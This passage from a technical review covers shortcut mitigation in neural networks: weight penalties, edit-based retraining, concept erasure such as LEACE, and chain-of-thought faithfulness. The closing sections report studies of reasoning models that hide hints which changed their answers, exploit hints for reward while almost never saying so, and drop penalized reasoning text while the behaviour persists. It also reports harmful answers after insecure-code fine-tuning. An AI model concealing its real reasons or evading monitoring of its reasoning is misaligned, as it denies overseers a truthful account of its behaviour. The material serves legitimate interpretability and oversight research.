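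The evidence that correcting one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on ImageNet pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, while the accuracy gain on cartons from adding a watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so that 6-point difference is three pictures. Training on pictures with added watermarks greatly reduced reliance on the watermark, and the drop in accuracy on mismatched backgrounds grew only from 5.19 to 5.34 points. The changes on UrbanCars are 10 to 50 points, which are much harder to attribute to chance.

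Their own remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image. Another layer estimates which kind of alteration a new image shows and weights those layers' answers accordingly. It did well on UrbanCars without labels for individual images, but its designers had to know both shortcuts and how to alter them.

### When a penalty on weights favours the shortcut

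General penalties on a model's weights need no mask, so they might work against unknown shortcuts. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analysed when they do. Their linear model predicts an outcome from causes that researchers know about and from a mix of other causes and shortcuts that a pretrained network has learned. Researchers can't tell these other causes from the shortcuts, so the basic penalties apply to both, but not to the known causes.

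Suppose an unknown cause $u$ and a shortcut $s$ are identical in training and share a total weight of 1. The penalties treat them very differently:

- **L1** adds up the absolute weights. The total is 1 for every split between $u$ and $s$, so the model may put everything on the shortcut.
- **L2** adds up the squared weights. The total is lowest when each gets one half, so the shortcut keeps half the weight.
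- **Causal penalties** multiply each squared weight by one over the feature's estimated effect on the outcome. With estimates of 1 for the cause and 0.001 for the shortcut, the shortcut's share falls to 1/1001.

Hong and colleagues use the identical-copy case to prove that L1 offers no guarantee. They claim that L1 sets one of the weights to zero. This is wrong, because the L1 penalty is the same however the weight is split between the copies, but their conclusion still holds.

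They also state that L2 and causal penalties can never increase the weight on a shortcut. This is false in general. The proof derives a result for mixtures of features, then applies it to each feature separately. As a counterexample, suppose the outcome is $u_1+u_2$ and the shortcut is the same sum with a trace of noise. Without a penalty, the weights on $u_1$, $u_2$ and the shortcut are 1, 1 and 0. A small L2 penalty moves them to about 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, because this lowers the sum of squares from 2 to 2/3 and hardly affects the fit. An L1 penalty puts nearly all the weight on the shortcut, because one weight of 1 incurs a smaller penalty than two.

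Their own simulations show the same effect. When the shortcut was correlated with unknown causes, L1, L2 and a combination of the two called EYE increased the model's dependence on it. Only the causal penalty worked, but the researchers had given it the shortcut's near-zero effect in advance. When the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, all the penalties worked in a linear model, because the model could get the same information from features that were penalized lightly or not at all, but they failed in a neural network.

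On real data, the results depended on the correlations and the penalty strength. The penalties worked on coloured digits. In a sentence-pair task where negation words predicted the label, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also hurt accuracy.

A mask resembles a causal penalty in which a person supplies the estimates. It penalizes use of the marked feature but not the core feature, which solves the problem of telling them apart. However, it also leaves every unmarked shortcut unpenalized.

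### Losing a cue that happened to help

In UrbanCars, the background and the object are independent within each class, so neither can stand in for the other as the second grey square can. Suppressing one still made the other more damaging. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen without any weight moving.

Suppose feature $j$ points to the correct label with probability $\rho_j$, independently of the other features once the label is known. With two equally common labels, the evidence from the features then adds up. Each contributes its log-odds,

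$$s_j=\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

with a plus sign if it points to the correct label and a minus sign if it points to the wrong one. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these contributions. To suppress a shortcut, Alavi replaces it with a random value in every training example. It then points to the correct label half the time, so its log-odds are zero, and the other contributions stay the same. For an example whose core feature is intact, the margin in favour of the correct answer is

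$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j$$

where the sums cover only the shortcuts still in use. The model is right if $M$ is positive.

In this example, a core feature is right 90 percent of the time, a background 95 percent and an object 80 percent, which gives log-odds of 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. When only the background misleads, the margin is $2.20-2.94+1.39$, or +0.64 using unrounded log-odds, and the model is right. Suppressing the object leaves $2.20-2.94$, or −0.75 unrounded, and the model is wrong, even though its weight on the background has not changed. The next table gives the margin for every combination.

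| | Nothing suppressed | Object suppressed | Background suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only background misleads | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only object misleads | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Lowest margin | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

Suppressing a helpful shortcut always lowers the margin by that shortcut's log-odds. The answer changes from right to wrong exactly when the old margin was positive but no larger than that amount.

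The lowest margin nevertheless rises with each shortcut suppressed. It occurs when every remaining shortcut misleads, and it equals $s_{\text{core}}$ minus the sum of the remaining $s_j$, so suppressing another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms. In this model, a group's accuracy never falls as its margin rises, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall either. It may stay the same, as it does here when only the object is suppressed and the lowest margin remains negative.

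The order of suppression matters. In the example, suppressing the background is enough because the core feature outweighs the object, but suppressing only the object is not enough. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between strong and weak shortcuts in transformers that classify images. Models trained with informative backgrounds did worst on altered test images, those trained with informative watermarks did better, and those trained with both fell in between. The researchers infer that eliminating a weak shortcut may increase reliance on a strong one, though they compared different training sets and did not suppress either shortcut in a trained model.

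Alavi proves the same additive rule for noiseless data. In that setting, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, and each feature's squared size takes the place of its log-odds in the rule. Both proofs cover only linear models with independent shortcuts, so whether deep networks follow the rule has to be tested empirically.

### Four shortcuts in a deep network

Alavi added four shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95 percent of the time. Without correction, ResNet-18 scored 99.2 percent on ordinary test images and zero percent on its worst group. A network could reach about 73 percent accuracy using the animal alone. Alavi trained networks with every combination of suppressed shortcuts and tested each network on every combination of misleading shortcuts.

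Worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 70.9 percent when all four shortcuts were suppressed, and the worst group's margin rose at every step. Of 512 predicted changes in group accuracy, 72.5 percent were statistically significant, and 97.6 percent of those went in the predicted direction. When a newly suppressed shortcut had been counteracting another that still misled the model, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

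Groups whose misleading shortcuts were already suppressed were predicted not to change, but they lost 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was suppressed. In these cases, the network had misjudged the animal, but a helpful shortcut had corrected the answer.

The changes were smaller on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, probably because a pretrained network recognizes birds well. Suppressing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on photographs where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 percent to 93.4 percent with the background suppressed, 85.8 percent with the watermark suppressed, and 98.2 percent with both suppressed.

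### Telling the two causes apart

A model can look more dependent on a second shortcut for two reasons. Its weight on that shortcut may have grown, as with the grey squares, or it may have lost a cue that used to compensate. Accuracy falls in both cases on test images where only the second shortcut misleads, so images where both shortcuts mislead are more informative. With two grey squares that point to the same wrong digit, moving all the weight from $a$ to $b$ leaves the output unchanged. If the model instead stops using one misleading cue and its other weights don't change, accuracy on images where both mislead should rise.

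By this test, much of the effect in UrbanCars seems to come from losing a useful background cue. Domain-independent training, which gives each type of background its own output layer, raised accuracy from 28.4 to 69.5 percent on images where both the background and the object mislead. Accuracy was almost the same, 67.7 percent, on images where only the object misleads, so the background had largely stopped mattering. The fall from 86.4 to 67.7 percent on those images is roughly what one would expect if the model no longer benefits from the background.

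This explanation alone doesn't account for some other rows. Group subsampling with object labels raised accuracy only from 28.4 to 30.7 percent where the background and the object both mislead, although the object no longer had much influence. The network may have come to rely more on the background. It may also have learned less about cars, since balancing the groups this way leaves only about a tenth of the training images. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the object's influence but lowered accuracy where both mislead to 10.1 percent, a drop that losing a cue cannot cause on its own.

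A more direct test is to change the second shortcut in the same images before and after the correction, and compare how much the output changes. The test should measure changes in the raw scores, not just count changed answers. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts in the cat and dog photographs, changing one rarely altered the answer because the other seven outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on score changes found all eight.

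### Suppressing shortcuts one round at a time

Alavi turns this test into a training procedure called PEEL, for "propose, edit, evaluate, learn":

1. Someone proposes kinds of edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, and the program applies them to images held out from training.
2. The program measures how far each kind of edit moves the network's scores, compared with harmless edits such as cropping.
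3. An audit of a sample of edited images rejects any kind of edit that too often changes the object itself.
4. The program retrains the network on edited images and repeats the test until no edit has more effect than the harmless ones.

On a rebuilt version of UrbanCars, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0 to 94.1 percent, while GroupDRO reached 80.5 percent using labels for both shortcuts. When either shortcut was misleading, PEEL's accuracy stayed within about two points of its accuracy on the usual mix of images. But these results relied on exact edits, which were possible because the images are built from separate layers. A version of PEEL that proposes its own edits and makes them with a generative model reached 72.0 percent. On CelebA, that version scored 42.8 percent, slightly below plain training. The generated edits rarely damaged the object but often failed to change the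 shortcut.

The audit matters because an edit that changes the object and keeps the old label teaches the network to distrust the core feature. If $p$ is the probability that the core feature is right and $R$ is the summed log-odds of the remaining shortcuts, Alavi's linear model gets every group right only if the share of bad edits stays below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

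In the worked example, with only the background suppressed, $p=0.9$ and $\sigma(1.39)=0.8$, which gives a limit of 12.5 percent. With both shortcuts suppressed, the limit is 50 percent. The limit was lower for the bird photographs, where 5 percent of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent with only the background suppressed. Alavi attributes the lower limit partly to the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

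### What carries over to explanation penalties

Only Ross and colleagues penalize explanations. Li and colleagues compare methods that edit, reweight or resample the data, Hong and colleagues penalize weights, and Alavi edits the training images.

The argument about lost help should carry over, because it depends only on the network no longer using a cue, whatever the cause. If a mask over the background made a network ignore backgrounds, the network could no longer use them to help classify cars next to a misleading object. If the penalty merely changed the explanation, the network would still use the background, and accuracy on those cars would not fall for this reason. A drop in accuracy on those cars can therefore be a sign that the penalty worked on the shortcut it targeted.

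The size of the effect may differ, though. Alavi's theory assumes that every training image is edited. In simulations with only half the examples edited, the suppressed shortcuts kept some weight and only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred. Explanation penalties often have limited strength and use masks on only a fraction of the images, so they may also leave a shortcut partly in use.

A mask penalizes only the marked pixels, so the network can shift weight to a correlated feature in the unmarked ones. The toy images show that an explanation penalty can cause this shift, but not how often the network moves to another shortcut in real photographs. The dark corners in the skin-lesion network's heat map could be an example of such a move, but a shortcut that shows up only after a correction may have been there before. In one of Alavi's runs with bird photographs, the search identified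 the watermark only after the background had been suppressed, although uncorrected networks trained on those photographs already relied on both.

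## Does removing a concept inside the network work better?

Unlike a grey square, a writer's gender, a speaker's accent or the overall brightness of an X-ray has no fixed place in the input, so a mask can't cover it. But the numbers that a layer of the network passes on, its activations, form a vector, and a property such as gender often corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these vectors. Training can then target that direction instead of a set of pixels.

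To find the direction, someone first labels examples as having the property ($t=1$) or not ($t=0$). Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, then compute

$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t(x)-\bar t\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$ and the bars mark averages. This $h$ points from the average activation of examples without the property to the average of examples with it. A more common method trains a probe, a classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and uses the weights of a linear probe as the direction.

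The two methods can give quite different directions. Dreyer and colleagues inserted shortcuts into images and measured how the activations of VGG-16, an image network, changed. The average change had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with $h$, where 1 means the same direction, but below 0.6 with the weights of linear probes. A linear probe is trained to separate images with the shortcut from images without it, and the direction that best separates them need not be the direction in which adding the shortcut moves the activations.

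### Penalizing sensitivity to a direction

If $f$ is the output as a function of the activations, Dreyer and colleagues add the penalty

$$\big(\nabla_a f(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

This is an input-gradient penalty applied to a concept instead of a pixel. It grows when a small step along $h$ changes the output. It can also apply to a single class, so a network can learn to ignore timestamps when it identifies a fish but still use similar features to recognize a digital clock.

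The table gives accuracy in percent for VGG-16. In the last three columns, every test image contains the shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Plain training, no shortcut in test | Plain training | Input-gradient penalty | Concept penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays; brightness | 78.8 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
| Skin lesions; message hidden in the pixel values | 76.2 | 34.9 | 42.8 | 57.0 |
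| ImageNet; timestamp | 68.7 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 |
| CelebA hair colour; shirt collar | 93.7 | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 |

Brightness and the hidden message affect the whole image, so the mask for the input-gradient penalty had to cover everything, including core features. The concept penalty did far better in those cases. For collars, which a mask can cover, the two penalties performed almost equally. The concept penalty added about 20 percent to training time, compared with 73 percent for the input-gradient penalty.

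These accuracy gains are evidence of a real change in behaviour, but the concept is still in the network. Dreyer and colleagues froze all layers up to the one where they measured $h$, so that the direction could not move during training. The activations at that layer therefore contain the shortcut exactly as before, and a probe could still recover it. Only the later layers learned to respond to it less, and on the skin photographs the correction was incomplete, with the corrected network scoring 74.3 percent without the hidden message and 57.0 percent with it.

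The researchers measured the remaining sensitivity along $h$, the direction they had penalized. For shortcuts confined to part of the image, such as the timestamp, they also measured how much attribution fell on the shortcut. Measuring sensitivity along $h$ would not detect a later layer that used the shortcut through another direction, or through a step that is flat at the training examples, as with input gradients.

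They also tried a method that changes the activations after training, by setting their component along $h$ to its average for images without the shortcut. This sometimes worked well, but with another network, EfficientNet-B0, it lowered accuracy on skin photographs without the shortcut from 84.2 to 19.7 percent, evidently because removing the direction also removed other information the network needed.

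### Training against an adversary

If the activations contained no trace of a property, no later layer could use it. Adversarial removal pursues this by training the network together with a probe, the adversary:

$$\min_{\text{network}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\big(L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_{\text{adversary}}\big)$$

The adversary learns to predict the property, which lowers its own loss $L_{\text{adversary}}$. The network learns to do its task while raising that loss.

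Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on tweets. Their recurrent networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age group. The race labels were automatic estimates based on location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

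During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, so the concept seemed to be completely removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. The table gives the new probe's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Attribute | Network trained without adversary | Network trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
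| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary resembles a guided explainer in that the network learned to make that particular probe fail, while a held-out probe still recovered part of the information. The held-out probe identified race correctly 56.0 percent of the time on the development data and 59.7 percent of the time on tweets from outside the training and development data. Using five adversaries at once lowered the development figure to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could no longer learn its task.

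Recovering an attribute from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) therefore measured reliance on a shortcut by comparing the network's accuracy on examples where the shortcut misleads with that of a classifier trained not to use it. Adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation words in a sentence-pair task, but not to zero. It made no significant difference on two collections of tweets. On synthetic text, ordinary training produced no reliance on the shortcut, but adversarial training introduced some.

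### Projecting a direction out

Projection edits the activations directly. If a linear probe has weights $w$, subtracting the component of $a$ along $w$ gives

$$a'=a-\frac{w\cdot a}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot a'=0$ for every input, so this probe always gives the same answer. Other linear probes may still recover the property, because many directions can carry it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a new probe on the edited activations, projects out its direction, and repeats until linear probes fail.

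Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of concept removal to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings. A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent. Another nonlinear probe, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance, so one nonlinear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

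*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that so many rounds may be unnecessary. Projecting out a single direction, based on the difference between group averages, protected about as well against linear probes and disturbed the rest of the space less.

### How a probe removes the wrong thing

How well a projection removes a concept depends on the direction it projects out. Suppose a layer has an activation $x$ that is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and an activation $y$ that is positive for men and negative for women. The task is to identify the profession, so $x$ is the core feature.

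| Group | Share of the data | $(x,y)$ | After projecting out $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurses | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurses | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female surgeons | 5% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The sign of $y$ always gives the gender, so the ideal probe has weights $(0,1)$. Projecting out that direction would leave $x$ intact. But a max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, would have weights $(1,1)$, because all four groups are then 1.41 from the boundary. With weights $(0,1)$, the nearest examples are only 1 away.

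Projecting out $(1,1)$ moves male surgeons and female nurses to the same point, so no later layer can tell them apart. A classifier that uses only $x$ gave every surgeon a score of 1 before the edit, but now gives male surgeons 0 and female surgeons 2. The edit has therefore made a fair classifier depend on gender. A second probe can still distinguish male nurses from female surgeons, but projecting out its direction too removes all the remaining information.

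Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen generally. Even if the concept's own features predict it perfectly, a max-margin probe also uses core features when those separate the examples nearest the boundary. They also applied null-space projection to classifiers trained not to use the shortcut, which a good method should leave unchanged. Accuracy fell to chance on the sentence pairs and below 60 percent on the tweets at every level of correlation between shortcut and label except zero.

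Stopping the projections early, at the round where accuracy began to drop, did not solve the problem. On the synthetic text, with shortcut and label agreeing in 80 percent of examples, changing the shortcut at that round shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any projection.

Kumar and colleagues kept the final classifier fixed in these tests, which makes damage more visible. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the final layer after projection and still saw large losses when the correlation was strong. In a sentiment task where 80 percent of the tweets in each class came from one racial group, projection reduced the gap between the groups' true positive rates from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. Some of this loss comes from giving up a useful shortcut, but a classifier trained on balanced data reached 76 percent, so projection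 probably removed core features too.

### The LEACE guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a single edit based on averages. It proves that, for any convex training loss, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The "if" direction holds because convexity makes a linear probe's average loss on a group at least as large as its loss at the group's average activation. When all groups have the same average, the probe therefore can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

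The edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change is

$$a'=a-W^{+}P\,W(a-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $P$ picks out the part that covaries with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

In the surgeons-and-nurses example, the average is $(0.8,1.2)$ for men and $(-0.8,-1.2)$ for women. Equalizing these averages removes the direction $(2,3)$ and leaves only the combination $3x-2y$. Its value is 1 for male surgeons, −1 for female nurses, −9 for male nurses and 9 for female surgeons. Both genders now average zero, and the sign still shows the profession. But each value belongs to only one group, so a nonlinear probe can recover gender perfectly. Even the rule "positive means male" is right 90 percent of the time. Ordinary training of a linear probe would not find this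 rule, because its rare errors are so far from the boundary that the loss they add cancels the benefit of the correct cases.

Real networks show the same limit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attribute had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance, while nonlinear probes reached 0.86 to 0.90.

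*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to close this gap by using a nonlinear probe's gradients to decide how to move each activation vector. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. Earlier erasers designed against one family of nonlinear probes did not work well against other families.

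### Why equal averages are the wrong target

Suppose a linear score averages $m$ for nurses and $m+d$ for surgeons, regardless of gender. In the example, 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women are surgeons, so men average $m+0.9d$ and women $m+0.1d$. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, so $d$ must be 0, and the score then contains nothing about profession. He et al. prove more generally that when label and shortcut are correlated, an edit that equalizes the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the shortcut linearly readable within at least one class.

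This may explain a result in *LEACE*, which removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies labelled by profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after the researchers refitted the final classifier. This gap is measured within each profession, where the guarantee does not apply.

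He and colleagues studied a shortcut in detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. In their collection of 19,237 X-rays, 88 percent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. The next table gives AUC for activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

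| Measurement | No edit | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small nonlinear network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung, only images without a tube, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE removed much of the linear classifier's ability to detect collapsed lungs, yet a probe given the diagnosis could still often identify which patients had a tube. The classifier also became worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a tube than in those without one, the reverse of its original bias.

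Their own version equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. In the surgeons-and-nurses example, the difference between men and women is $(0,4)$ in both professions, so this edit removes exactly the gender direction and leaves $x$ intact. On the X-rays, it recovered about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, but nonlinear probes found tubes about as easily as after LEACE. The researchers wanted to protect patients' privacy, not to correct a shortcut. On images without tubes, the linear classifier scored highest with no edit, so neither edit worked as a correction there.

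Another way out is to remove the correlation first. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, weight each training example with label $y$ and shortcut value $v$ by

$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

In the example, this gives male surgeons and female nurses a weight of 0.56 and the two rare groups a weight of 5, so all four groups count equally. The difference between men and women is then $(0,4)$ again. Makar and colleagues train the whole network with these weights and a penalty on any difference between the distributions of its activations for $v=0$ and $v=1$. This penalty compares groups, whereas ActDiff compared two versions of the same image. Because it covers whole distributions and not only averages, in principle it also works against nonlinear probes. But the measured difference can be small on the training data and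 larger elsewhere, so the researchers reject models that show a significant difference on held-out data. They also show that using the penalty without the weights biases the model.

Weighting and editing within classes both need examples that break the usual pattern. In each of He and colleagues' five test splits, only 34 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. Without any such images, the data could not separate the tube from the disease.

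### A shortcut that is partly legitimate

In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) studied networks that grade learners' spoken English. Better speakers usually say more, so word count had a rank correlation of 0.659 with human scores, but its correlation with the scores of a network that graded transcripts was 0.874. A network that graded the audio relied too much on speaking time, which had a correlation of 0.705 with the network's scores and 0.450 with human scores. Learners might therefore get better grades just by talking longer.

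Neither network receives the length as an input, so there is no input gradient to penalize. Gao and colleagues penalize the output instead:

$$L=-\rho(\hat y,y)+\lambda\,\rho(\hat y,n)$$

Here $\rho$ is a differentiable version of rank correlation, $\hat y$ are the network's scores, $y$ the human scores and $n$ the word counts or speaking times. Some dependence on length is reasonable, so they suggest raising $\lambda$ until the network's scores correlate with length as much as the human scores do. This took a $\lambda$ of about 0.13 for transcripts and 0.17 for audio. For audio, agreement with human scores fell moderately. The correlation with the speech recognizer's confidence, which they did not penalize, changed little at first, so the effect was fairly specific to length.

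The study did not train probes on the networks' activations, which may still fully encode length. Padding an answer may also still raise its grade, even though the correlation between length and grade across many speakers is human-like. One could test this by adding repeated sentences to an answer and grading it again.

### Removing concepts from language models

Editing one layer of a language model doesn't prevent later layers from making the concept linearly readable again. *LEACE* therefore edits every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits have already changed. Using this method to remove information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, raised the prediction loss of the language model LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69.

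The study presents this as strong evidence that the model relies on parts of speech. Kumar and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because removing a concept can also remove whatever correlates with it. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 for the same concept, so the size of the increase depends on how much else the edit removes.

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) applied the projection during fine-tuning. One of their tests used a known side effect, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They used interpretability tools to find directions in the activations that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, and projected these out while fine-tuning the model on the code. Because a direction that has been projected out can't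 help lower the training loss, training doesn't push the model to use it. This made harmful answers about ten times rarer without changing the training data or worsening performance on the training task.

That change in behaviour appeared on questions unlike the training data, so it is stronger evidence than a failed probe. It doesn't show that the concept is absent from the activations, because a model could represent it along other directions or nonlinearly. In 2023, *LEACE* left open whether gradient descent would get around such constraints by encoding the forbidden property in a completely nonlinear way. The same worry is part of a wider dispute over whether to train on a model's internal signals at all.

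## What follows for training language models to reason as intended?

Reasoning models are language models that write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers often take this text as the explanation of the answer, but like a heat map, it can leave out a shortcut. Suppose a model switches its answer to a multiple-choice question from A to B because the question includes a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If its chain of thought argues for B on the merits without mentioning the professor, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. A developer could penalize such explanations, reward more informative ones, or train only the answers and leave the chain of thought alone.

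### Reasoning text is not an attribution

Attributions can change only if the function that the network computes changes, even if only in its slopes at the training points. But a chain of thought is part of the model's output, so training can change its text directly without changing how the model reaches its answers.

The text can also be part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model reads what it has written before it answers. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning text and $a$ the answer, then

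$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,z)$$

A penalty on wording changes the first factor, the probability of writing each text. Whether the answers also change depends on the second factor, the probability of each answer given the text. Suppose 60 percent of the model's texts mention the professor, and the model answers B 80 percent of the time whether they do or not. Training that eliminates the mentions then leaves the rate of B at 80 percent. But if the model answers B 90 percent of the time after texts that mention the professor and 20 percent of the time after the others, the rate of B falls from 62 to 20 percent. Here the hint affects the answer through the text, so changing the text changes the answer, provided that the second factor stays the same.

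Training can shape a model's chain of thought without rewarding or penalizing the text directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) treats the chain of thought as a latent variable, an intermediate quantity that training optimizes indirectly when it rewards the final output. When training does penalize undesirable reasoning text directly, it can remove that text while the undesirable behaviour persists, as Baker and colleagues found in a 2025 study at OpenAI.

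### How often models mention a hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, raised the rate at which models mentioned hints only modestly before the rate levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

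Young repeated the measurement on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to a language model judge, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters hardly predicted it.

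These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, though they look much better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader criterion, and the model may have changed. The choice of judge greatly affects the results. For hints that cite a professor, the main judge found acknowledgment in 53.9 percent of cases, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models found it in 97.3 percent.

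By a rough keyword count, hints came up in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so a user who saw only that model's final answers would not have learned about the hints.

Young also compared only one run with the hint and one without, so some models may have switched answers by chance. In those cases, a text that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in OpenAI's own tests by running each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. They use 18 runs of each kind to select questions on which the intervention has a clear effect, and the other 12 to measure the result. Before this correction, one test appeared to show reasoning becoming less informative during training, but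 the change turned out to be noise.

Omitting the hint also doesn't prove that the rest of a chain of thought is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, and that checks for particular words can mislead. A hint might lead the model to recall a true fact about B, which it then states and uses to reach its answer. The account would be incomplete, but the reasoning in it would still have affected the answer. The omission is still a problem for someone who wants to know whether the model depends on the professor's hint, and comparing answers with and without the hint tests that more directly.

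### Training the answer to ignore the cue

Consistency training leaves the explanation out of the loss and works on that comparison. It relies on the fact that a model often answers well when nobody suggests an answer, and trains it to behave the same way when someone does. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, the original model first answers the prompt without the cue. Training then makes that answer $y_{\text{clean}}$ more probable when the cue is present:

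$$L_{\text{BCT}}=-\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{clean}}\mid x_{\text{cue}}\big)$$

This resembles the counterexamples that CAIPI generates from a person's corrections, except that the model supplies the label. If the model answers wrongly without the cue, it learns to give the same wrong answer when the cue is present. The method therefore teaches consistency rather than correctness, but it needs neither correct answers nor a list of forbidden reasons.

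Activation consistency training (ACT) applies the same idea inside the network:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb E_{t,l}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2$$

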